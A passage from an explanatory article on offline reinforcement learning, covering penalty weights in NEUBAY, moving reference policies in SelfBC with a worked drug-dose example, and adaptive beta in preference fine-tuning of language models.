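| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
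| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly lowered the score on six of eight low-quality datasets but hardly affected the medium-expert ones. Some individual datasets also showed large gains that are not visible in the averages. With a suitable penalty, the score rose from 54 to 106 on the hopping robot's medium data and from 25 to 48 on its random data. The comparison favours a weight of zero because the researchers chose the other settings without a penalty and did not retune them.

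Two of those settings control caution indirectly. One is the share of real rather than simulated records in training. The paper describes a large share of real records as a softened regulariser that limits trust in the models. The other is the learning rate of the policy's memory. A low rate limits overestimation. The researchers tuned both settings in the true environment, separately for each dataset. They suggest tuning them within the learned models instead, as TOReL does for other learners, but have not tested this.

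It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's success comes from adapting during use. A version without memory scored 76 on the standard robot datasets, compared with 80 for the full method, and did slightly better than the full method on the narrower ones. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where the version without it scored 1. The researchers recommend NEUBAY for low-quality data or moderate coverage, where the policy can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

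### Changing the constraint during training

*SelfBC*, the 2024 study that compared different imitation weights, argues that policies become overly cautious when the recorded behaviour serves as a fixed reference. Its method instead ties the policy to a moving average of the policy's earlier versions, so the reference can improve as the policy does. Hu, Ma and colleagues likewise update their reference policy during training.

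In the earlier drug-dose example, novices recorded a dose of 4 and the ideal dose is 10. With a squared-distance penalty and α = 9, the learner moves a tenth of the way from the reference to the ideal, giving 4.6. If each new dose becomes the next reference, the second step gives 5.14, and after 22 steps the dose is about 9.4. With these repeated updates, α affects how fast the policy approaches the ideal dose but no longer determines where it ends up.

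Moving the reference also carries the policy toward a wrong estimate. If the program mistakenly estimates the ideal dose at 20, a fixed reference limits the dose to 5.6, but after 22 updates a moving reference allows 18.4. The practitioner must therefore decide how quickly to move the reference and when to stop, and both choices depend on how much to trust the estimates. *SelfBC* reports that its method outperforms other policy-constraint methods on simulated robots, where the researchers could check the resulting policies.

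Developers of language models face a similar choice when they fine-tune a model on human preferences. A common objective is the reward minus β times the model's divergence from a reference version, so a larger β means more caution. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch of training examples, raising it when the model clearly separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones and lowering it when they are close. The developer still chooses a starting β and how strongly β adjusts to each batch. Quality here refers to pairs of answers rather than the skill of whoever produced them, so the method does not settle how caution should depend on expertise. Even a well-chosen β may not be enough if the reference version has too narrow a range of behaviours. Ni, Jain and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning often makes a language model's existing behaviours more or less frequent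 without reliably discovering new ones.
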